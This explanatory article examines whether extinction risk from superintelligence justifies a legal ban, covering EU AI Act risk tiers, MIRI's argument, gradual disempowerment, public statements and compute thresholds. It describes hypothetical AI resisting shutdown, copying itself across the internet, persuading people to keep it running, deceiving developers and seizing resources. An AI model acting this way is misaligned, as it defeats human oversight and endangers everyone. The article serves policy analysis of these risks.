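# Extinction risk from advanced AI as grounds for a legal ban

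## What a prohibition tier is and what extinction risk means

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence often sort AI systems into tiers. Developers have few or no duties in the lowest tier and more in higher ones. The top tier, called the prohibition tier, bans a system or a particular use of it altogether. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want this tier to include artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, arguing that it could kill every human being. This would ban something that does not yet exist because of a harm that has never happened, and informed people disagree about whether the risk of extinction is enough to justify that.

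### How a tier works

A tiered rule needs a trigger, which is the test that places a system in a tier, and a set of duties for each tier. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines risk tiers as categories of expected harm that fix in advance which safeguards apply at each level. This matters because a company with a finished product and a launch date is badly placed to judge how dangerous the product is. As an example, the memo divides the range of risk into "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable".

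To draw the lines between acceptable and unacceptable risk, Caputo and colleagues look to nuclear power and aviation, where risk managers estimate both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In their illustration, society might accept a minor harm that is 85% likely and a serious harm that is 1% likely, but refuse the minor harm at 95% and the serious one at 5%. The numbers only illustrate the method, but they show how a few percentage points can decide whether a serious harm is acceptable. The illustration stops at "serious harm", so it doesn't show how much lower the limit should be for human extinction. Caputo and colleagues hold that governments and public deliberation, not companies, should settle how much risk society accepts.

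Adding safeguards may move a system into a lower tier. If no safeguard brings the risk down to an acceptable level, the developer should not deploy the system. Caputo and colleagues add that an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever its developer does, as long as attackers can remove or get around safeguards, which they currently can. They want developers to classify a system before training begins, based on forecasts of its abilities, and to classify it again during training, after training and after release, because new techniques can make an old model more dangerous.

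This works best when someone can quantify the harm. Caputo and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet do so for AI that escapes human direction, because the possible outcomes vary so widely. When the harm can't be quantified, they would have risk managers write representative scenarios, with the full scenario marking the top tier and partial versions marking lower ones. Extinction poses a problem for this method because nobody can wait to observe the full scenario. Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers, which are margins of error that keep borderline systems out of too low a tier, and they want them to widen as the risk rises.

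### The European Union's AI Act

The best-known tiered AI law is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The lowest level covers systems of minimal or no risk, such as spam filters and video games. The Act adds no rules for these systems, which make up most of the AI in use in the EU. The next level covers systems that call for transparency. People who talk to a chatbot should know that it is a machine, and deepfakes need a visible label.

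High-risk uses come next. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides who gets a loan or assists a surgeon's robot. Before selling such a system, a provider (the company that supplies it) will have to assess its risks, use good training data, keep logs and documentation, arrange for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses in listed sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. The top level, "unacceptable risk", is the prohibition tier.

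*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) presents a tool built to help engineers and managers classify their own systems, which shows how the trigger works in practice. The tool turns the Act into a sequence of questions. Does the Act cover the system, or does an exemption such as military use apply? Is it an AI system in the legal sense? Does its provider intend it for one of the prohibited practices? Does it belong to a regulated product or a listed high-risk use? Does it interact with people or generate synthetic content? A system can fall into two levels at once, such as being both high-risk and subject to transparency duties. None of the questions concerns how powerful the system is overall.

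Article 5 contains the bans. By the Commission's count it prohibits nine practices, eight of them since February 2025:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping facial images in bulk to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to infer protected characteristics
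- real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces, with narrow exceptions

Violating the European Union's AI prohibitions can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission. The first ban in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* is typical in that it forbids placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but not building it. It applies to systems that deploy subliminal or deceptive techniques which distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

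In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added two more bans, which the Commission counts together as the ninth prohibited practice. They cover systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. A provider breaks them if the system is intended to generate such material. A provider also breaks them if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A deployer, the person or body that uses the system, breaks them only by using it to generate such material.

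The second of those conditions is the closest Article 5 comes to a capability test. A company can fall under the ban for what its system is able to do, even if it never meant the system to do it. But the ability counts only where safeguards are missing, and only for one narrow kind of output. The European Union's legislators wrote in the preamble that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, video or audio. The grounds for the whole list of banned practices are also quite different from extinction risk. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the practices violate fundamental rights and EU values such as human dignity, and that only new legislation can change the list.

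### General-purpose models and the place of superintelligence

The most powerful AI comes under a separate part of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models such as the language model behind a chatbot. These models can perform many tasks and serve as the base for many products, which makes them hard to sort by use. The four risk levels therefore apply only to AI systems, as the *Risk levels* page of Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes.

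The strictest of those rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations). A provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore covers whichever models lead at the time and sets no fixed level of ability above which a model is too dangerous to sell.

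The European Union's *Article 55* gives providers of these models four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The legislators had something like the extinction worry in view, and they responded with these duties rather than a ban. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the systemic risks, and the Commission elsewhere gives escape from human control as an example.

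Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duties. It can request documents, evaluate models and require corrective measures. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses or otherwise breaks the rules faces fines under *Article 101* of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is less than half the ceiling for a prohibited practice. A recall could take a dangerous model off the European market, but it applies to one model at a time, whereas a prohibition tier forbids a whole class in advance.

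Suppose a company in Europe trained a superintelligent model. The Act would mostly not apply while the company was only researching and testing it, because research, development and prototyping before release are exempt. Once the company put the model on the market, the duties for systemic risk would apply and the Commission could seek the model's withdrawal. Article 5 would apply only if somebody marketed or used a system built on the model for a listed practice, such as social scoring. A system designed exclusively for military or national security purposes would fall outside the Act. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page describes the four levels as categories for "specific uses of AI", so the top tier does not cover superintelligence as such.

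### Triggers by use, capability and compute

The AI Act uses three types of trigger, and much of the argument over a ban on superintelligence depends on which one a legislator picks.

Under a use-based trigger, whether a system is banned depends on its purpose. Regulators can apply this trigger without measuring the system's capabilities, and it suits harms from deliberate misuse. It is a poor fit for superintelligence, because the fear is that such a system could be lethal whatever its owners intended.

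A capability threshold is set by what a system can do, as shown by tests. It is more directly tied to the danger, but Caputo and colleagues point out that the tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do and may overlook the risks of a model with a "jagged" profile, strong at some tasks and weak at others. The harm a capability does also depends on who gets access to it and what defences they meet. Tests also require an existing model, so a threshold meant to apply before training has to rely on forecasts.

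A compute threshold applies the law once a system's training or running uses a set amount of computation. A developer can count the planned operations before training starts, so this is the easiest trigger to apply to a system that does not exist yet. However, computation is only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, which is why Article 51 lets the Commission amend its threshold. Caputo and colleagues add that final abilities are harder to predict from training inputs when models are specialised for biology or do more of their reasoning while answering. The EU treats compute as evidence of capability, so a provider can contest that inference.

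### Extinction and related terms

Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would not count as extinction, because more than 800 million people would survive. The difference matters for law because courts and legislatures mostly respond to harm after it happens, by compensating victims, punishing offenders and amending laws, and nobody would be left to do this after extinction.

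Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, with or without extinction. People might live on, perhaps in comfort, under systems they could no longer overrule. The term "existential risk" usually covers both disempowerment and extinction, so an estimate of existential risk is not an estimate of extinction risk alone.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches humans across most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence far exceeds humans at essentially all of them, although legal definitions differ. One suggested route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system does the research that produces a more capable successor.

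Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct the system or shut it down. Caputo and colleagues instead apply "loss of control" to any AI that pursues goals or takes actions contrary to its designers' or users' intent, which is closer to misalignment. The two are worth keeping apart because people can still repair a misaligned system if they can switch it off. A common extinction scenario runs from misalignment through loss of control to disempowerment and then death, and it could stop at any of these points. Extinction could also happen without misalignment, if people used an obedient system to make a weapon that killed everyone.

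Different views of these dangers lead to three positions on the prohibition tier. The first is to ban superintelligence outright, before anyone builds it. The second is to limit the tier to a few plainly unacceptable uses and govern powerful models through duties. The third is a conditional ban, which takes effect only when a system reaches a stated level of capability or risk and lifts when stated safeguards exist. A developer might show that they exist with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

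## The case for banning superintelligence outright

Some researchers believe that anyone who builds superintelligence with today's methods will probably kill everybody, and they want governments to ban its development. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the problem for two decades. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for an immediate halt to development. MIRI's *The Problem*, first posted in February 2025 and written independently of the book, gives a shorter version of the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds a draft treaty. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI reaches a similar conclusion in *Taking control*, written for the United Kingdom's 2023 AI Safety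 Summit and reissued in 2025.

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Developers are trying to build superintelligence.
2. Training shapes how an AI system behaves without giving developers precise control of its aims.
3. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims could disempower or kill everyone.
4. Nobody could correct the first serious failure.
5. So no licence condition can make building superintelligence acceptable today.

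Supporters differ in how confident they are in this argument. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, claim only that success is far from guaranteed, and they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. A reader can therefore find the book's title overconfident and still accept most of the case for a ban.

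That title is deliberately blunt. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a split among people who worry about AI. Incrementalists think a moderate tone keeps academics, companies and governments listening, while MIRI thinks the public may respond to someone who states the case without hedging.

### Developers are trying to build superintelligence

Scher and colleagues report that many AI companies openly aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. Miotti traces the danger to "scaling", the practice of building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. Most applied AI research, such as work on cancer detection or trading algorithms, does not involve scaling, so Miotti expects a ban to leave most of the field unaffected.

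MIRI argues that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the level of the best humans. One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of the board game Go and played better than any human three days later, without studying a single human game. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can sometimes give a system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also expects each improvement to speed up the next as AI systems do more of the research.

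Go is a narrow game, though, and broad skills may behave differently. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one user proposed the milder claim that once AI competes with human professionals at a task, people usually fall behind within a handful of years. Another replied that this version makes the case for an AI takeover considerably more complicated. That seems right, because a few years of roughly human-level systems would give people time to study them and use them for safety research. MIRI answers that AI-driven research would shorten this period. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of this. It also reports the sceptics' view that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

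The political scientist James Fearon raises a more basic doubt, asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That answers Fearon as far as forecasting goes, but it helps legislators much less, since a criminal prohibition has to define what it forbids.

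### Training does not give precise control of aims

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can fix a faulty line. An automated training process produces a modern AI model by adjusting hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can edit the weights to give a model a chosen goal, or say with certainty why a model made a particular choice.

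MIRI divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would still be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more fundamental problem and offers evolution as a precedent. Natural selection "trained" humans only to spread their genes, but they came to want other things, such as sweet and fatty food. Those wants helped them spread their genes until people invented junk food. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful may acquire some other aim that produces helpful behaviour during training and different behaviour later.

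Very different aims can produce the same good behaviour. Rendall and colleagues note that trainers reward a system for what it does but largely don't know why it does it. MIRI adds that the most important current technique, training a model to give answers that people rate highly, fails once people can't judge the answers. OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that its alignment methods would not scale to superintelligence. It set up a team to find better ones and disbanded it ten months later.

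All this shows that developers have no guarantee a system's aims will turn out well, but not that they will turn out badly. A review in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, lists the difficulty of alignment among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open in their book. Evolution is a single precedent, and MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. Some writers hope that a superintelligence would discover the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues answer that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings converge on moral truths, and that a system that recognised those truths might still not act on them. Even so, Rendall and colleagues treat a clash between its goals and human ones as uncertain.

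A more practical objection is that AI could do the alignment research. Anthropic has a team working towards this, and OpenAI had one with the same purpose but disbanded it. Scher and colleagues argue that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would pose more of the danger they are meant to remove. Either way, researchers would need systems that are already aligned, or that people can safely get useful work from even if they aren't. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. That admission makes the premise a claim about what anyone can currently demonstrate, so how strongly it supports a ban depends on whether developers must prove safety or their critics must prove danger.

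### A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone

MIRI doesn't expect a superintelligence to hate people, but argues that a system able to finish long, difficult projects has to keep working towards a result and find ways around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish does this on a board, with no feelings about its opponent. If people didn't intend the result the system is working towards, then anyone who tries to switch it off or retrain it is also an obstacle. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and influence.

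MIRI infers from this that humanity might die in several ways. The system could use resources that people need to live. It could kill people because they might build a rival superintelligence with different goals. It could also kill them as a side effect, if self-replicating machinery produced so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable, perhaps within months.

MIRI imagines a superintelligence as at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than normal people, which would fit about two hundred years of thinking into every week. MIRI concedes that technology wouldn't advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time, but it expects such minds to rely on simulation and on very small machines or engineered microbes that they can test quickly.

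Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume, as people often do, that someone could switch off a superintelligence. They argue that it would foresee the attempt and could copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems to gain leverage, or persuade people to leave it running. They conclude that the only chance to stop it would come before it reached superintelligence. Their argument is convincing for a system that already has these powers but applies less to a weaker one, so the chance to stop it depends heavily on how long the weaker stage lasts.

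Another objection is that a superintelligence might keep people around as trading partners. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything gains from trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one. For example, once people had cars, they stopped relying on horses and slaughtered the surplus ones for glue. Even when both parties gain from trade, Ricardo's law doesn't guarantee that the weaker one will earn enough to eat.

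Critics also object that MIRI can't describe in advance what a superintelligence would do. MIRI replies that not knowing the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing the winning numbers doesn't give a lottery ticket a 50% chance of winning. It argues that most possible goals would leave no room for human life. The comparison works only if training picks goals more or less blindly from that enormous range. The odds of survival could be far better if training on human writing and human ratings narrows the range to goals people can live with.

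### Nobody could correct the first serious failure

Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail and then fixing them. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that this won't work for superintelligence, and compares making it safe to launching space probes.

NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could fix faults from Earth. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the engineers permanently lost contact and could not send a fix. Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that a means of correction doesn't remove the underlying danger. A developer who plans to retrain or shut down a faulty superintelligence relies on a mechanism that the fault could disable.

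NASA's Mars Observer, launched in 1992, illustrates the limits of testing. It went silent after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked slowly in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth could have reproduced eleven months of those conditions. MIRI thinks AI testing has the same limit, because tests on a system that has no real chance to seize power can't reveal what it would do once it had one.

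Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay quote three alignment researchers who objected to earlier versions of this argument. Paul Christiano expects to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error before the decisive moment. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith points out that people still learn from failures that don't kill everyone.

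Yudkowsky's defenders say he never denied any of this. The question is whether people would learn enough, which the essay's third example addresses. From 1929 France fortified its borders based on the lessons of the First World War. Its commanders estimated that a German attack through the Ardennes forest would take at least three days, and probably a week, which would leave time to bring up troops. The Germans came through faster, and France fell. The French army had learned from many earlier battles, but it had no chance to fight that campaign again.

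One commenter observed that the remaining disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Stories about Mars and the Ardennes can't be used to estimate that. Another commenter noted that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and succeeded. Having a single attempt makes failure much worse without making it more likely. The likelihood of failure depends on how difficult alignment is, so the single-attempt premise can't make up for weakness in the earlier premise about training.

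### Why a licence would not be enough

Governments license many dangerous activities, from running reactors to selling drugs, and some people would treat advanced AI the same way. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are rarely the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but they reject licensing here because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, including the regulator who would have to write the conditions. An inspector can check whether a developer has followed a known safe method, but can't do much if none exists.

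Miotti makes a related case against the voluntary policies under which AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities. Under these policies, companies keep scaling their models until a test reveals danger, whereas companies in other high-risk industries have to show that their plans are safe before they go ahead. The tests would also need complete lists of dangerous abilities and scenarios, which nobody has. And no company has safeguards that would provably make a model safe if a test found it dangerous. Miotti's last two objections would apply equally to a compulsory licence that relied on the same tests.

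Even so, Miotti's own plan includes licensing. It caps the computing power used in training. Developers working somewhat below the cap could proceed if they gave positive evidence of safety. Only one internationally run project could work above the cap, and only in secure facilities. MIRI is stricter. It says a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, whether a company, a democracy or a dictatorship built it.

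Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to ban superintelligence until it is closer, because no one can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a government would have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which takes more invasive monitoring. More people would also have more advanced chips. MIRI suggests that governments start by building an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical systems to shut down the most advanced AI projects. It hopes this will win wider support in the near term than a full ban, because it would also help with smaller accidents.

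Others would rather build defences, as societies do against most technologies. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would keep up in every field. Biological weapons may be cheaper to use than to defend against, and cyberattacks could outpace repairs for a time even if defenders eventually won. They also expect superintelligence to produce new classes of weapon, and think at least one would almost certainly be too hard to defend against.

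The proposed ban could end once alignment research had a record of solving its problems over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls against misuse and theft existed. It resembles a licence whose conditions nobody can currently meet. A conditional ban would allow development until somebody detected danger, but this proposal keeps development illegal until supporters of the technology make their case. The argument therefore depends on placing the burden of proof on developers, and the case for doing so is strongest where a mistake could not be undone.

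### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future through ordinary competition, even if AI never made a sudden leap and no system seized control or conspired against anyone.

They start from the fact that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people reasonably well. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger part, they think, is that the institutions can't function without people. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy's output, and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people as workers and as customers. States need taxpayers and soldiers. Even brutal regimes have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs.

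If AI did almost every job better and more cheaply, companies and states would no longer depend on people's work. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose to competitors that let AI decide. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Each change would make the others harder to resist, because companies enriched by automation could pay for lobbying and media that favoured more of it.

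Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose their say over where the economy is heading. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford to live. The paper treats extinction as a plausible end to this process. This could happen even if every AI system were aligned with its owner's wishes.

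Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this scenario behave too passively. Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows the process. Societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course, and Jedlička thinks major conflict over AI is more likely than people quietly going along with it. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the question of why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it, and answer that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, and that AI may give states enough influence over culture to make organising harder. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but not why it would fail everywhere. Jedlička's objection therefore weakens the claim that the process can't be reversed more than the claim that it could begin.

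Gradual disempowerment is an awkward reason to ban superintelligence, because it requires AI that outcompetes people at nearly every job, which is closer to AGI. A law that forbade only systems far beyond human ability could fail to prevent it. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict more, because it is meant to halt progress before AGI can automate AI research. Kulveit and colleagues themselves emphasize research and policy to measure and protect human influence, and they say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

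### Supporters with other reasons

Many people support a ban for reasons that have little to do with misalignment. Scher and colleagues welcome these supporters and list other harms a halt might prevent: mass unemployment, wars set off by AI that undermines nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks, new biological weapons, and surveillance that lets a few people hold power indefinitely. But they say humanity could probably survive all of these. By their account, the case for treating extinction differently from other harms therefore rests on misalignment.

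Taken alone, most of these other dangers are reasons for regulation rather than a ban. Misuse depends on who can get hold of a model and what safeguards it has, so a government can respond with security rules, checks on customers and limits on release. It would need a ban only if no safeguard held up against determined attackers. Unemployment calls for economic policy, and a halt would at most give governments more time to develop it.

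The risk of war is harder to address with a ban, because the race itself creates the danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that a contest between the United States and China could push both to automate nuclear decisions and could tempt one to strike before the other gained a decisive lead. They recommend that the United States work on AI safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. Their argument supports restraint and arms control, but a ban in one country would do little to reduce the danger.

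The risk of concentrated power comes closer to justifying a ban by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if a company aligned a superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in existence. Perfect alignment would make this worse, since the system would obey them. A licence could still require public ownership or shared control, so the argument is strongest against private development. Scher and colleagues also accept that their own proposal, which includes tracking chips and monitoring researchers, creates opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they judge this danger smaller than those of the present course.

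Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues for a ban on grounds of national sovereignty. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the defence think tank RUSI, Browne argues that superintelligence is worse than nuclear weapons because a bomb can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. Browne wants the United Kingdom to ban development domestically, then build a coalition for a global ban. This security argument depends on the claim that nobody could control such a system. Without that claim, a state worried about its sovereignty might decide to build the system first.

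### From a priority to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a much more modest text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposed no law. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns and to show how many shared them.

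More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the extinction statement when The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three leading AI companies, were among them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, that professors at Chinese universities signed, and that no leader from Meta had done so.

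These signatures are good evidence that people building the technology were concerned about extinction. They don't show how likely each signatory thought extinction was, or what each would do about it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the work to stop, signed the same sentence as Altman, whose company continued it.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg Law covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Under the statement, the ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The public support condition is unrelated to extinction, because it would keep a system banned even if every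 scientist considered it safe but the public didn't want it.

Hinton and Bengio signed again, and so did Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's press release, also lists five Nobel laureates, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Prince Harry and Meghan. It names none of the three company heads who signed in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

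The number of signatories measures support for a demand that people made for many reasons. The statement's introduction lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control before extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that grooms children and serves advertisements. Signatories also differ on what they are asking for. Browne wants to prevent development outright, whereas Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Nor did signatories have to agree on a definition of superintelligence. The statement's introduction defines it as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, and the press release on "most" of them.

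## How proposed bans define the prohibited systems

Drafters who fear that superintelligence will kill everyone define the prohibited systems by a proxy that is easier to recognise than the danger itself, because no inspector could apply the words "systems that might kill everyone" to a particular machine. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI both set their firmest limits in terms of computation. A bill in the US Congress uses a comparison with human abilities and a list of warning traits. The definition in a UK Parliament bill depends on whether a system could overpower the British state.

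All four proposals are meant to prevent a machine that surpasses every human at everything, and all four probably would. They differ much more in how they treat the AI that companies sell today.

### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) appeared in February 2025, eight months before the institute's call for a prohibition. It sorts AI into five tiers, RT0 to RT4, mostly by counting how many of three properties a system has to a high degree:

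- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out tasks of many steps, or complex actions in the world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but the 2023 language model GPT-4 does not.
- **Generality:** it has a wide range of uses, handles tasks nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

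A system with none of these strong properties is in RT0, and no requirements apply to it. A system with one is in RT1, and national authorities audit its safety before deployment. A system with two is in RT2, and its developer must register the training run and submit an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. The institute compares this requirement to nuclear power regulation, saying that US regulators require a study putting the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million.

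A system with all three properties is in RT3, which the institute equates with AGI. The developer needs official approval of a safety and security plan before training such a system, and a mathematical proof that it meets its safety requirements before deploying it. Authorities must certify that proof wherever people can use the system.

RT4, the institute's prohibition tier, is defined by computation rather than by a count of properties. It covers any system that uses more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP) for training, or more than 10^20 FLOP per second for inference (running the finished model). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the inference limit equals roughly 100,000 of these chips at full speed. The same chips would take just under four months to reach the training limit. The proposal does not specify whether the inference limit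 applies to each copy of a model or to all copies combined. If it applies to all copies combined, a chatbot could become illegal because more people use it, even if its abilities don't change.

The proposed RT4 ban would last until countries jointly agree to lift the cap. The institute names no penalty for violations.

RT3 requires formal verification, which may already amount to a ban. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a program meets a written specification. Engineers do this for some chips and cryptographic software. For RT3, the specification would have to cover cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and resistance to malicious use. The institute also wants proof that the system will never resist being turned off.

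No developer can supply such a proof for a large neural network today. Someone would first have to define mathematically what counts as resisting shutdown, for a system that can write emails, hire people and run code on other machines. The proof would then have to cover billions of weights whose workings nobody fully understands. Better automated theorem provers would help with the proof but not with the definition. The institute describes neural networks as unverifiable black boxes, and hopes that AI systems will instead write checkable programs that do the same work.

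For AGI built the way companies now build it, RT3 is in effect a ban on deployment, but it is weaker than RT4 in two ways. First, a developer could escape RT3's ban on its own by producing the proof, without waiting for governments to agree. Second, RT3 allows training once the authority approves the plan, so a company could own an AGI that it is not allowed to release. This gap is serious if the danger begins in the laboratory, as it does in most of the scenarios that motivate a ban.

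RT4, the prohibition tier, also has a gap, because it is defined only by the number of operations used. It would ban a less capable model that used 10^28 operations but not a superintelligence that needed only 10^26, which would fall in RT3.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty regulates computing resources, so inspectors would never have to apply that definition. It forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under monitoring. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it at a monitored site.

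Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, and real training runs usually run at less than half that speed. Someone with a hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore evade monitoring within a few weeks, but would need more than four years to break the ban.

MIRI would limit training compute to 10^24 FLOP, which is a thousandth of the Future of Life Institute's proposed limit and a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Leading companies passed MIRI's limit years ago. A low limit leaves a margin of safety because better algorithms could let developers build dangerous systems with less compute.

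Even with this margin, there is some reason to think that clever methods could produce human-level AI under the limit. Joe Carlsmith has estimated that about 10^15 operations per second would probably suffice to match what a human brain does. At that rate, a person reaches the age of 30 after roughly 10^24 operations. The estimate is very uncertain, and nobody knows how to train a machine that efficiently.

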